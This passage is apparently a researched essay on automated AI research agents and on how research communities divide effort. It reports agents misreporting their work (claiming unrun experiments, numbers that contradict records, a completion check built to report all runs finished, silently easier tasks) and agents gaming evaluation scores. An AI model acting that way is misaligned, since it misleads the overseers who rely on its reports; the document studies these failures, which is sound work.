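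Over 500 iterations, surface diversity barely changed on any task, while the number of clusters fell by 50% to 70%. On the instruction task, the spread across categories fell from the equivalent of about six equally common categories at iteration 30 to about three at iteration 300. In the language-model task, the first 50 iterations mixed many kinds of change, but by iteration 200 about 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. A detector that used only the code, without a language model, put the late-stage figure at 71%. One agent lengthened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, from 200 steps to 240 at iteration 257, then cut it to 220 at iteration 289.

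He and colleagues explain the narrowing by three effects that reinforce each other. Language models' training data contains far more about tuning learning rates than about unusual loss functions, so the models propose that kind of tuning more often. Small adjustments also pass the acceptance rule more often than structural changes, which often make things worse. Finally, the agent sees its own accepted edits and proposes more like them. Suppose 60% of proposals are adjustments, and the rule accepts 30% of those but only 10% of structural changes. Adjustments then make up 82% of accepted edits. If the next round of proposals has that same mix, adjustments make up 93% of the edits accepted in that round.

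A control experiment suggests that the agent's narrowing did little to find generally useful changes, although it can make sense for an agent to make more of a kind of change that works. In the control, a program replaced the agent and picked at random from 200 edits that the language model had written at the start. Random picking raised the loop's own score only about half as much as the agent did, but 74% to 81% of its gains carried over to tests outside the loop, compared with 38% to 49% of the agent's. By these figures, random picking achieved between 81% and 98% of the agent's gain on the outside tests, so nearly everything the agent gained by studying its own results was on the score it could see.

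The same control suggests that the original gap did not arise mainly because the outside tests covered different material. If it had, random edits would have lost as much. He and colleagues also applied 12 published improvements known to work, and on average 93% of their gains carried over, compared with 11% for eight edits designed to exploit the loop's own test.

### A remedy in three parts

He and colleagues then added three components to the loop:

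1. Reweighting. The model proposes eight edits at a time, and the program picks one at random, giving each a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is its category's share of the last 20 accepted edits. A category that supplied half of them gets a weight of 2, and one that supplied a twentieth gets a weight of 20.
2. Memory. The program stores the descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits and rejects any candidate whose description is too close to one of them.
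3. A gate. Every ten iterations, the program compares the gain on the loop's score with the gain on an audit test that the agent never sees. If the gap is too wide, it restores the last version with an acceptable gap and tells the agent that it has done so, without giving any numbers. This happened about three times per run.

They tested each part alone and in combination, averaging over the four tasks.

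| Loop | Share of gain that carried over to the audit test | Fall in number of clusters | Gain on the loop's own score, relative to the ordinary loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| Reweighting only | 58% | 46% | 99% |
| Memory only | 61% | 39% | 98% |
| Gate only | 67% | 55% | 95% |
| Reweighting and memory | 71% | 28% | 99% |
| All three | 79% | 21% | 98% |

The gate uses the audit test, so it could overfit to it. On further tests that no part of the system had access to, the full version carried over 74% of its gain, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. Of the individual parts, the gate is the most effective at keeping gains real, but it does little to reduce the narrowing. Reweighting and memory together do better on both counts without using any outside test. Making the model's choices more random, a common suggestion for getting more varied output, barely helped.

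Some of the improvement in variety is built in, because the memory rejects edits with similar descriptions and the cluster count is based on the same kind of similarity. The carry-over to unseen tests is not built in, so it is better evidence that variety helped. It also fits the results from archives. The memory works much like the archive in novelty search, and the categories are a description of behaviour chosen beforehand from the logs of other machine-learning agents. But the loop uses novelty only to decide which edits to try, and it still keeps only those that raise the score.

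Most of these figures average three runs per task, which is few for agents this erratic. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which runs agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, reports that two runs of the same agent with identical seeds and hardware can end at meaningfully different scores. The small size of the trained models is a further limit. He and colleagues repeated the instruction task once with a model of 8 billion parameters, and 44% of the gain carried over, almost the same as the earlier 46%. In a single run of 1,000 iterations, the share fell to 31%. The narrowing also appeared with two other proposing models, with a different coding agent, and in a small trial where the agent was speeding up a log analysis program. Nobody has run the test on the training of a frontier model, where each experiment costs far more and hundreds of small adjustments would be too expensive.

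Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in *The Agentic Scientist*. They say that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and engage in "myopic hill-climbing", which can make them behave like flexible programs for tuning numerical settings. The paper comes from Sakana AI, which offers its own system as part of the solution, and the claim isn't based on an experiment. It is, however, consistent with the finding that 74% of edits adjusted the optimiser or the schedule.

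Their system runs several workers in parallel, each following a different hypothesis. One agent writes down a falsifiable hypothesis and a plan before a second agent runs anything, and the system can periodically clear the accumulated histories while keeping the best program. Yet a worker replaces its best program only with one that scores strictly higher. When the researcher has only a written brief, an agent drafts the evaluation program from it before the search starts, so even an open question is given a score.

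### Six days on somebody else's question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do without such a score. Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central research question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but was not yet public. The paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The agent can't look up the answer, because it isn't on the web, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

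They did this for two papers. The first is about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The second is about a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is about to become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

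Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, so the opening ideas weren't the problem. Both were also impressed by the literature reviews. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on rented processors.

The agents went wrong in choosing which ideas to pursue. The agent on the personality question planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it tried one, saw a basic positive result, and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent on the detector question tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial data. The agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, so these weak tests eliminated the best ideas first. The second agent had more than 100 hours left and could have returned to any of them with a better test, but it wrote a paper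 arguing that no detector of the kind requested could work. Its one positive result was a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. This detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

Both agents also had a reviewing agent that saw only the finished draft. Over about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses failures on 100 research tasks, suggests that this is common. It reports that in 82.5% of the analyses the agent found a fatal flaw, wrote it down and reported its conclusion anyway.

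Both agents spent less than half of their model budgets. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing and can't tell how much an agent can do in an hour.

These agents complicate the case against objectives because they settled early on something modest and stayed there, as a hill climber does at a local optimum, even though they had no score to maximize. The comparison is imperfect because they did have a goal, to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, and the reviews gave them a rough measure of how close they were. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that the agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the second agent towards its negative result.

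### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew an AI had written them. These reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The AI reviewers had no approach to defend and found many of the same faults, which is somewhat reassuring. But the AI reviewers might also have rejected a good paper, and neither of these was good enough to test that.

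Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and the interpretation. Before the runs, the team asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them, so the predictions were partly too pessimistic.

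*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents the results to a wider audience, and a reader's reply to it concerns that software. The reader argues that the experiment measured the model and the software together, because keeping track of a budget, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in reviewers depend on both. Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated part of this and repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its maker's own software. Most of the failures recurred, including tests too small to settle anything. But this agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. It had tried many hypotheses cheaply and started scaling one up only after most of the budget was gone. Agents in both setups therefore misjudged the budget, but only the first setup left money unspent. The second agent also tested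 its ideas on a real data set, an improvement on the first.

### Directions from fifteen papers

In a larger study, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The scientists supplied 15 directions in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each direction with the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. The agents could read every condition in advance, so they did not have to decide what to aim for.

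About half of the research directions have a measurable goal, such as reconstructing a function faster than existing methods. The rest are exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops predicting a simulation's results. In those, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question, and it has no single metric to measure its progress.

A judge based on GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times on whether it was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions passed on all three, and 114 failed on honesty. In 90 cases the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done.

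| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Conditions specific to the direction met | Submissions passing the whole integrity check, of 15 | Submissions meeting at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
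| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned experiments at two settings but left four of those experiments out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that script, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished. In 34 submissions, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall without trying another approach, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. In 21, it replaced the task with an easier one without saying so. For any given agent, time spent on a paper had no clear relation to how many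 conditions the paper met.

No submission passed, but the standard was strict, since missing any one condition meant failure. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions would meet them all only 21% of the time. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there are no human papers to grade by the same list, and a careful scientist might also miss a required file or two. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and a contestant, and it came first under its own grading, though it failed all 15 of its own submissions. The figures for particular faults, such as reporting experiments that nobody ran, are therefore the most convincing.

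These faults seem to conflict with the results of the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 in those evaluations, but all 15 of that model's submissions to Lee and colleagues failed the integrity check. Different definitions explain part of the conflict. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception in support of a more attractive conclusion, while the integrity check also catches careless mismatches between a paper and its code. The setups also differed. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had instructions to double-check the agents working under it, and it caught five false or misleading reports before they reached the paper.

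The table also shows that such results go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity conditions, and its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90.4%. GPT-6 Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues tested neither newer model, and their follow-up experiments may turn out differently with them. But the gains in honesty were larger than the gains on the scientists' own conditions, and even GPT-6 Astra produced only one submission that was both honest and complete.

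None of these studies isolates the effect of having a score, because the tasks, models and graders also changed. Lee and colleagues' directions come closest to a fair test, since only some have a metric and the agents and judge are the same for all of them. The pass rates above combine directions with and without a metric. If agents did equally badly on both, the main obstacle would be carrying out a long project, and the missing metric would matter less than Kirgis and colleagues suggest. They note that agents have beaten human experts at several tasks that a program can score, including training small language models.

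In all of these experiments a person chose the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses its own question and produces a revised paper without any research input from people. AI reviewers that had not been calibrated against human decisions rated its papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. In development runs, the kind of research the agent produced changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area, so whoever wrote them still strongly influenced what the agent studied.

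## How a research community should divide its effort

A searcher working alone has to split a limited number of trials between exploiting the best idea so far and exploring others. A research community can do both at once if some members work on ideas that look less promising. Philosophers of science have built models to study how many members should do this and whether any would choose to.

### Six researchers and two methods

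Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts from cases in which a stubborn minority helped its field. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended phlogiston, a substance that earlier chemists thought burning things released. Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out so long, but it did chemistry no harm to have someone give the theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, and it turned out that the continents do move.

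Kitcher treats the division of effort as a question of how many researchers should work on each method. Each method has a return function *p*(*n*), the probability that it solves the problem if *n* researchers work on it. The function is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at the method's intrinsic promise, because more work can't make a method suit the problem.

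Suppose, as an invented example, that a community of six researchers can work on two methods, which succeed or fail independently. With n researchers, method A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and method B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so A is twice as likely to succeed as B when the same number of people work on each.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
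|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.200 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.805 |

The sixth researcher on A adds about one percentage point to the community's chance of success. Working alone on B, the same person would succeed a fifth of the time. A would have failed in 22.5% of those cases, so they would add 4.5 points to the community's chance.

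However, a researcher who only wants to be using the method that finds the answer should choose A. At the best division, someone on B has a 0.30 chance of being on a successful method, and moving to A would raise it to 0.775. A is the better choice under every division, because even a lone researcher on A succeeds with probability 0.40, while all six together on B succeed with probability 0.39. Six researchers with this aim would therefore all choose A, and the community would be less likely to find the answer than at the best division.

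### Credit for being first

Kitcher's remedy is to give the scientists a less noble motive. They want a prize that goes to whoever finds the answer, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A researcher's chance is then the method's probability of success divided by the number of people using it. With all six on A, each has a chance of 0.131, and anyone who switches to B alone has a chance of 0.2. After one person has switched, the five on A have a chance of 0.155 each, and joining B would lower that to 0.15, so they stay. The community settles with five on A and one on B, which gives it a 0.820 chance of success.

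This calculation counts the prize twice when both methods succeed. Kitcher assumes that they can't both succeed, but here they do 15.5% of the time when five researchers use A and one uses B. If each group is equally likely to finish first in those cases, the lone researcher on B has only a 0.1225 chance of winning the prize and goes back to A. The prize works better when A is more crowded. With twelve researchers and the same assumption about who finishes first, the community settles at nine on A and three on B. Its chance of success is then 0.869, compared with 0.800 if everyone uses A and 0.874 at the best possible division.

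Science has a prize of this kind, the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to distribute people and money across research programmes. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well where making the same discovery a second time adds little for society. Sharing one prize matters in the example because, if every researcher on a successful method got full credit, each would again compare 0.775 with 0.30 and choose A.

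The prize can fail to draw researchers to a second method when that method needs a critical mass. Suppose a method needs ten people to reach its full promise, and that one researcher achieves 2.8% of it and five achieve half. These figures follow from one of Kitcher's return functions. If method A's promise is 0.6, method B's is 0.3 and all 40 members of a community use A, each has a 0.015 chance of the prize. Anyone who switched to B alone would have a 0.0084 chance, so nobody does. But if a laboratory head moves five people to B at once, each of them has a 0.03 chance. Kitcher concludes that a little local autocracy can make a community more flexible.

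All this assumes that scientists know the return functions and where everyone else is working. Kitcher replies that this idealises scientists' ordinary sense that too many people are using a method. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good distribution doesn't depend only on such an invisible hand, since institutions inside and outside science also affect who works on what. For example, a funder that issues golden tickets can get people to work on B without relying on anybody's ambition.

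### Mavericks and followers on a landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled scientists who don't know how promising an approach is until they try it. Each point on a 101-by-101 grid represents a research approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The height of a point is the approach's significance. Most points have zero significance, but there are two smooth hills. A scientist who moves off one edge of the grid reappears on the opposite edge.

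In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, three kinds of scientist move around a landscape of research approaches with two hills. Controls ignore their colleagues and try to climb when they find a slope. Followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon measured how long a population took to find both peaks and how much of the hills it explored. Followers did worse than controls, and mavericks did far better than either. In mixed populations, mavericks led followers to produce more, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

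A maverick behaves much like novelty search with a shared archive, but the landscape doesn't test Lehman and Stanley's claim that ignoring the objective helps when the objective misleads. The hard part is finding a hill in a large desert, and once a scientist is on a slope, it leads straight to a peak.

The result also rests on a faulty comparison. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports programming errors in two of the three rules. According to the published description, a control on flat ground walks in a straight line and turns occasionally, but in the program it stood still 98% of the time. Alexander and colleagues compared the published figures for controls with the performance of two very simple rules, using ten scientists per population.

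| Rule | Populations that found both peaks | Average steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and Muldoon's controls | 95% | 6,075 | 2,553 |
| Walk in a straight line and never turn | 99.8% | 1,855 | 1,430 |
| Wander at random, then climb any slope | 98.9% | 249 | 141 |

The random wanderers had an unfair advantage, because they could see which way a slope went while the controls had to find out by trial. The straight-line walkers ignored significance and were still about three times as fast as the controls. Much of the mavericks' lead therefore came from comparing them with scientists who hardly moved. Alexander and colleagues also report that some populations in which everyone follows the same rule do better than mixed ones. On more rugged landscapes, learning from colleagues and dividing the labour helped only in particular circumstances, which scientists may have no way of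 recognising.

The criticism removes Weisberg and Muldoon's evidence, but dividing labour may still help for other reasons. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributes the suggestion that everybody should explore to implausible choices in the original model, and presents another landscape on which explorers and followers benefit from each other, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's figures in a different programming language, but this would not reveal an error in the original rules if the new program copied them. The paper also found that small changes to the rules can change the results in important ways, which makes the results a poor basis for deciding how many mavericks a real field needs.

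### How good communication can mislead

In Kitcher's model, everyone can recognise a correct answer when it appears. But scientists often have only statistical evidence, which can mislead them for a while. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, illustrates this with stomach ulcers. From 1875 onwards, some researchers suspected bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and saw no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers then gave up on the bacterial theory. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize for showing that they cause most ulcers.

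Each scientist who trusted a large, careful study behaved reasonably. Zollman had already modelled how such a community can go wrong in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), borrowing the set-up from two economists, Bala and Goyal. It works like this:

1. Treatment A succeeds half the time, and everybody knows it. Treatment B succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
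2. Each researcher starts with a randomly chosen degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better.
3. Anyone whose belief is above 0.5 tries B 1,000 times. The others use A, which gives them no information about B.
4. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. They repeat the last two steps until everyone uses A, in which case nobody produces evidence about B any more, or until everyone is nearly certain that B is better.

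Bayes' rule is simple to apply to beliefs written as odds, where a belief of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. A batch with *s* successes multiplies the odds on B by (0.501/0.499)^(2*s* − 1000). B has 480 or fewer successes in about one batch in ten. A batch with exactly 480 lowers the odds by about 15%, so a researcher with a belief of 0.53 drops to 0.49 and stops testing B.

In a fully connected community, everyone sees the same batches, so everyone's odds that B is better change by the same factor, and the community abandons B when its most confident member does. If B is better and each batch reveals little, the probability that odds of *o* to 1 ever fall to even is about 1/*o*. If ten researchers draw their starting beliefs uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the most confident typically starts at about 0.9. Averaging 1/*o* over that member's possible starting beliefs gives 1/9, so the community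 settles on the worse treatment about 11% of the time.

If the researchers are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only two neighbours' results, so an unlucky batch reaches only three people. The others keep testing B, and their later results can lead those three back to it. Zollman found that the ring was the most reliable network, followed by a wheel, in which one central researcher also shares results with everyone, and then full connection. Full connection was the fastest and the ring the slowest. He also simulated every possible network of up to six researchers, and the denser ones were less reliable on average.

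Premature consensus is agreement on one option before anyone has collected enough evidence about the others. It is particularly dangerous in Zollman's model because researchers then stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake. Transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the rival approaches and then ends, protects a community from this. Limited communication or stubbornness can produce it. When Zollman gave researchers very strong starting beliefs, fully connected networks became the most reliable, because nobody gave up quickly and everybody saw all the evidence. Stubborn researchers in a sparse network often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

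### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman said the ring's advantage over the other networks held whatever the difference between the two treatments. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wide range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. Larger communities also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original 50.1% success rate for B, fully connected communities found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, close to the 99% that the rough formula above gives. Ring communities found it in every run, but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for fully connected ones.

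The effect appears only when inquiry is hard because there are few researchers, small batches or nearly equal options. The ring was never less reliable than full connection, but under easier conditions it slowed the community down without making it more reliable.

In Zollman's original setting, the mistake also hardly matters, since the worse treatment's chance of success is only 0.001 lower. The loss could be larger if methods improve as people work on them, because two methods might look equal today although one would lead much further, and the community could abandon that one too early. Stanley and Lehman have this situation in mind when they write about stepping stones, but in Zollman's model each treatment's success rate is fixed. He acknowledges this limit and leaves the extension to later research.

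Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to hide data from scientists just when good data are scarce. They would rather have researchers keep investigating both options, or require more evidence before treating a question as settled. They also re-examined a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring network did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, and the fully connected network did better when they did it 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the options became easier to tell apart.

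There is also some evidence from people. Rosenstock and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) in which volunteers searched a space for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches.

Later work has shifted its focus from networks to diversity itself. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, published in 2024, argues that mechanisms as different as personal inertia, garbled communication and sparse networks all work by keeping several solutions in use until the group agrees. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members copy any solution better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best. Copying any better solution keeps good but not leading solutions in use for longer, much like Gupta and colleagues' method of sometimes building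 on a randomly chosen earlier program.

But whatever keeps a community divided can also delay its agreement on a theory that works, as Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* In medicine, the delay means more patients receive the worse treatment. Relying on researchers' stubbornness to maintain diversity is therefore risky, because nobody can schedule when it ends, whereas a funder can at least stop paying for a rival approach after a fixed period.

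### What the models assume about independence

These models all assume that each researcher contributes something separate. In the example of the two methods, each extra person on A halves the remaining chance of missing an answer that A could find, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. If everyone on a method made identical choices, six people would achieve no more than one. All six on A would then succeed with probability 0.40, while any division between the two methods would give 0.52. Dividing the group would raise the chance of success by 12 percentage points instead of less than four.

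The methods also have to succeed in different cases. If B succeeded only when A did, four researchers on A and two on B would have a 0.75 probability of success, compared with 0.788 if all six used A.

In the landscape model, scientists start in different places and turn in different random directions. Ten scientists with the same starting point and the same sequence of turns would explore no more than one. In Zollman's model, scientists start with different beliefs, and each batch of trials is a fresh random draw. More trials will therefore correct an unlucky streak, and the ring network works by giving the community time to run them.

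Palmer's mistake came from using a Gram stain, which doesn't show the ulcer bacterium well, rather than from an accident of that kind. Another 1,000 biopsies with the same stain would probably have misled him again. Keeping laboratories isolated would have helped only if some had prepared their samples differently. Warren used a silver stain, which pathologists used mainly for nerve tissue, and Zollman could not establish why Warren chose it.

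## Copies of one model as a research community

Isolating laboratories from one another helps only if they would do different things when left alone. A team of AI agents usually consists of copies of one language model, with the same training and much the same habits. Their outputs vary because the model picks its words partly at random, but they draw their ideas from the same distribution. Suppose a model proposes a certain kind of method 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of nine independent copies proposes it is about 9%. It would take 69 copies to raise that chance to 50%, whereas instructing one agent to try that kind of method would be enough.

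### Nine agents and a remote score

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried such a team on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

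*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on this problem. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Each agent proposed ideas and ran experiments on two small open models in its own isolated computer environment. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a shared store. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server that held the correct answers. Within five days, or 800 agent-hours, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the same task and recovered 0.23.

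The human figure comes from tuning four published methods, not from inventing new ones. The agents' figure is an in-loop metric because they could submit predictions as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede in effect turned the test set into a validation set. The agents also found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted.

Results on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made things worse on code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, where it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective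 method, but according to the technical report the method tested had scored 0.78, so nobody has tried the best method in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific models and data the agents worked on.

### Nine starting points or one

Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents under otherwise identical conditions, but gave them all the same prompt. Each agent in the first team had received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or reweighting the training data. The first team improved faster and finished with a higher score, although the second still reached almost triple the human baseline.

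To see what the agents were doing, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as ensembles, data filtering and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the entropy of the families in use,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six work on one family, two on another and one on a third, the three terms are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35, so the entropy is about 1.2 bits. If all nine work on the same family, it is zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common families that would be just as varied, which is 9 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

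The team with a common prompt soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, while the team with different directions kept its variety. This is idea collapse across a group. The narrowing that He and colleagues measured in a single loop suggests one cause, which is that models most often propose the ideas that appear most in their training data.

The comparison supports assigning directions, but it has two weaknesses. Each condition was a single team, and the confidence bands come from resampling agents within that team, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated. The directions also contained information. Someone at Anthropic thought a model's internals were worth examining, and an agent given that hint may have done better because the hint was good, not because its eight teammates had different hints. A third team whose nine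 members all received the same good hint would have separated the two explanations.

During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents more detailed guidance, in the form of a large pool of specific research ideas that Claude wrote in advance, but agents that worked from it made much slower progress. The pool was skewed towards self-training, and more sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and an agent committed to one wasted computing time that it would otherwise have redirected. The researchers saw this pattern across many development runs but did not test it at full scale.

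They also have doubts about evolutionary search over ideas, as in MAP-Elites and related methods. Such a search can keep variety by favouring neglected directions, but it uses only each idea's score. If a training run fails because of a badly chosen setting, the search may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training log can fix the setting and try again.

### Ten more problems

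In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the exercise in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. Before a team began, other agents surveyed the published research and gave the survey to all five copies. The team then proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and posted scores to a forum and a leaderboard. The teams worked for up to 48 hours and produced 1,601 methods across the ten problems.

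For each problem, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. On the seven problems for which human safety researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method also beat the best human one. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Most teams ended up working on one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on a well-known paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Anthropic says the agents converged on methods favoured in the research literature. The teams still changed methods on two problems, switching from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation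 about halfway through, when it began to score better.

To track the narrowing, the researchers sorted each problem's methods into seven to ten families and calculated the entropy over every stretch of 41 proposals. They divided it by the maximum possible for that problem, so that 1 means an even spread across families. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. The rest of the gain came after most teams had settled on a single mechanism, though three of the ten kept exploring to the end.

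Chen, Wen and Kirchner take this to mean that the exploratory phase is the productive one, but their own figures make that doubtful. Average evenness fell only slightly and stayed near 0.5. With eight families, that is about as much variety as 2.8 equally common families, so the average team was already narrow when it made its fastest progress. Most searches, varied or not, also find the easy improvements first. Across the ten problems, teams that explored more broadly did not score higher.

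Preventing convergence is a better way to test how much it hurts results. In two extra runs, a language-model judge had to rate a method as sufficiently novel before the agents could try it. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, well above the ratings of the human ideas. Their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In an automated audit, which holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So on at least one of the two problems, there was a better method outside the family that 95% of the proposals belonged to.

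### Junior researchers and senior experts

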